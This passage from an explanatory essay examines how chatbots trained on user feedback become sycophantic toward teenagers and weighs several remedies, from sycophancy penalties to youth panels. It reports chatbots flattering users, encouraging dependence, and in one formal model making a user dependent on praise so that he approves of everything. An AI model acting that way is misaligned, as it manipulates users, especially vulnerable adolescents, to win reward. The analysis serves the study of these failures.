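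The account of how raters work is plausible, since they usually judge a reply without learning what happened next. But Jiao and colleagues illustrate the adults' preference with an imagined case rather than measuring it. They cite an analysis of 15,000 human judgements in which people tended to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs, but it didn't examine replies to adolescents. In the best available comparison, a study by Kim and colleagues, parents choosing for their children also preferred the friend-like chatbot, but by a smaller margin than the adolescents did. Using the parents' judgements instead of the adolescents' would therefore have weakened the preference without reversing it.

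Jiao and colleagues propose a three-part solution. The first part is their sycophancy penalty, a deduction for replies that mirror the user's emotions too closely. A program trained on tweets would measure the emotional tone of the user's message and the chatbot's reply. The chatbot would gain nothing by taking the opposite tone, because the aim is neutrality.

The penalty has two weaknesses. It applies to every matching emotion, so the chatbot would lose points for sounding pleased when a teenager said she had passed an exam. It may also be too small. At the suggested settings, the largest possible deduction is 0.1 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.07 points. A reward model trained on the adolescents' choices in Kim and colleagues' study would score the friend-like conversation about 1.6 points higher than the other, so the penalty would hardly change which reply scores higher.

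The second part, a developmental constitution, replaces human raters with another AI model, which compares pairs of replies according to written principles. The company would then train the chatbot on this model's choices. One principle favours replies that separate feelings from facts. The other favours replies that help users solve a problem themselves over replies that give them a solution or unconditional comfort. Under these principles, a reply asking Maya what happened before her friend stopped answering would rank above one telling her that she deserves better friends.

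The third part, dynamic valence gating, would switch the chatbot between two modes while it is in use, based on a classifier's estimate of how agitated the user is. The chatbot would show ordinary warmth in calm conversations, but when it detected strong emotion, it would be instructed to stick to evidence and avoid unconditional validation. If the classifier misjudged the user, the chatbot could turn cold in a casual chat or keep validating an anxious teenager.

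Jiao and colleagues test none of the three. They propose having psychologists rate 500 pairs of replies, then running tests on simulated users and later on adolescents, using questionnaires to measure whether the adolescents get better at managing their emotions. They acknowledge that a deliberately neutral chatbot might respond coldly to someone in real distress, impose Western ideas about emotion, or drive users to a more flattering competitor.

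Adults would still have influence because they would write the constitution, but parents, teenagers and regulators could read and dispute it, which they can't do with thousands of separate ratings. The AI judge could also misapply the constitution, as the judge in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment often did with its instructions about deception.

### A separate model for teenagers

Instead of discarding minors' feedback, a company could train one reward model on adults' reactions and another on teenagers', then use each to train a chatbot for that group. The earlier example of gushing and plain replies shows what this would achieve. Teenagers, a fifth of the audience, hearted 30% of the gushing replies and 7% of the plain ones, while adults hearted 5% and 7%. A yes/no classifier would learn these scores:

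| Whose reactions the company uses | Gushing reply's score minus the plain reply's |
|---|---|
| Everyone's | +0.39 |
| Adults' only | −0.36 |
| Teenagers' only | +1.74 |

Separate training would solve the adults' problem, since their chatbot would favour plain replies. But the teenagers' chatbot would favour gushing replies more than four times as strongly as the shared one did. Excluding teenagers' reactions would give everyone the plain style, but only because adults in this example prefer it. Nobody has published the real figures for either group.

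A separate model makes more sense if the company also changes what it rewards. It could train the teenagers' version on the judgements of psychologists and teachers, for example, and use teenagers' own ratings only to detect replies that they find confusing or cold. The company would have to train and test a second model, with less data for each, and would still depend on the same unreliable age labels. If OpenAI's reported error rate applied, 12% of teenagers would get the adult version.

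ChatGPT for Teens does not test this remedy, because OpenAI did not train a separate model for it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the product as "the same capable ChatGPT" with extra tools, settings and protections. OpenAI relies largely on rules for how the shared model should treat minors. Under these rules, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

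Common Sense Media found that the launch hardly changed how ChatGPT talked about itself and its relationship with the user. Testers sent 168 prompts before and after the launch from accounts with stated ages of 13 and 17, and most of the replies were functionally the same. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both before and after the launch that they didn't have to stop. It also reliably refused romantic role-play, so the rules worked better for clear prohibitions than for how ChatGPT talked in general. It did not treat the two ages noticeably differently.

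Other aspects of its style did change. In conversations that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need outside help, nearly every reply contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. Replies also became about half as long, though many still ended by inviting the teenager to continue. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen mode may not have caused these changes. Meta's chatbot also asked fewer questions after training on hearts, but there is no evidence that the cause was the same.

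The teen mode also continues to collect preferences. In a test conversation, a supposed teenager described four days without sleep and hearing voices, and ChatGPT showed two replies and asked which one the user preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula uses this kind of choice, though Common Sense Media doesn't report whether OpenAI trained on the answers. It recommends keeping these requests out of conversations with someone in crisis, which a company could do without knowing anyone's age.

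Teenagers can also adjust the style themselves. Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that the settings let them make the chatbot warmer and more enthusiastic, which may conflict with the rule against encouraging dependence. For training, one advantage of such a setting over a heart is that it affects only the teenager's own chatbot.

### Fewer engagement signals

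A company could stop training on conversation length and return visits and use only users' deliberate judgements. This would remove the reward for keeping a teenager in a conversation she finds hard to leave. The best evidence for this approach is the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, in which ranking posts by what people said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility in their feeds.

The evidence from chatbots is less encouraging. Users give hearts to Meta's chatbot deliberately, yet training on those hearts made it say goodbye to people who were still talking. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, choosing replies that users were likely to agree with raised predicted retention almost as much as using a broad mixture of signals. A company could therefore drop every engagement signal from training and still produce a chatbot that keeps people coming back. To avoid that, it would also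 need to stop using retention to choose between finished versions, as OpenAI did when it chose HH.

Choosing replies by signs of engagement raised retention considerably at Chai, so a company that stopped doing this might lose users to one that continued. It would also have less data, since most people never rate anything, and would depend more on the few who do.

### Asking again later

A rating given mid-conversation may reflect a passing mood. The company could instead show Maya the same reply two weeks later, ask whether it helped, and train on the later answer. The timing can matter a great deal. In Kirk and colleagues' British trial, the relationship-seeking chatbot lost more than half of its lead in engagement ratings over the month.

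Later ratings are biased too, because people who have stopped using a chatbot are unlikely to answer. Suppose 100 teenagers heart a reply. A month later, 60 of them still use the chatbot, and 45 of those 60 think the reply helped. Of the 40 who have left, only 10 think so. If only current users answered, the company would record 75% approval, although the true figure is 55%. It could reduce this error by contacting some of those who left, but the extra messages might draw them back to the chatbot.

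Delay also makes the chatbot's influence harder to rule out. If the chatbot has changed what Maya wants, her later answer will reflect the change. The company could at least notice a shift if it kept both answers instead of replacing the first with the second.

### Rating with hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues (2025) let raters see the consequences of a chatbot's advice before judging it. In their main example, a customer who rates a shopping chatbot immediately may reward a confident claim that a product has a feature it lacks, but will not do so after finding out what the product does. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so the researchers had a language model simulate them. Chatbots trained on these hindsight ratings served users' actual interests better than chatbots trained on immediate ones, and a study with human participants supported the result.

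Shopping suits the method because the product either has the feature or doesn't. Some of teenagers' questions can be checked in a similar way. For example, a company could ask a pupil to rate an algebra explanation after trying a new problem without help. But to judge the reply about Maya's friend, the simulation would have to predict how two 14-year-olds will behave and how Maya will feel, and no one has shown that a model can do this reliably.

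Hindsight feedback also corrects misreporting, but it risks rewarding the AI for influencing the user. It resembles the final reward objective in the formal models, under which Leo's chatbot did best by making him dependent on praise, because he then approved of everything it had done. Simulated hindsight can avoid this if the person who judges the outcome has not been changed by the chatbot. A rater could read about a dependent 15-year-old and disapprove, even though the 15-year-old is satisfied. But that again raises the question of who the rater should be.

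### Asking teenagers as a group

A youth panel would give teenagers a say in how an AI is trained without treating each tap of a rating button as a considered judgment. The company, or preferably an outside body, would recruit teenagers of different ages and backgrounds, show them sample conversations, explain how the training works and let them argue about which replies are good. Their conclusions could become principles for an AI judge or instructions for paid raters.

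No published experiment compares a chatbot trained this way with one trained on hearts. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the panel would need time for discussion, since in a quick vote it would probably choose the friend-like chatbot. During the discussion, someone might ask whether the panel members would still want that chatbot after a year, or whether the same reply would suit a lonely friend. Teenagers could also correct a mistake that adults are likely to make. A psychologist may regard a reply as a useful challenge when a 14-year-old would find it patronising and stop reading.

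OpenAI states in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that it works closely with teenagers, but the advisory groups it names there consist of experts. In any case, consulting teenagers about a product's features is different from letting them influence what its training rewards.

Panels are slow and small, and their members may be more confident and articulate than the teenagers who rely on chatbots most. Members also grow up, so a company would have to replace them every year or two. If they all use the chatbot themselves, it may already have partly shaped their idea of a good reply. A panel should therefore include some teenagers who rarely use chatbots, and its organisers should record where their judgements differ from the others'.
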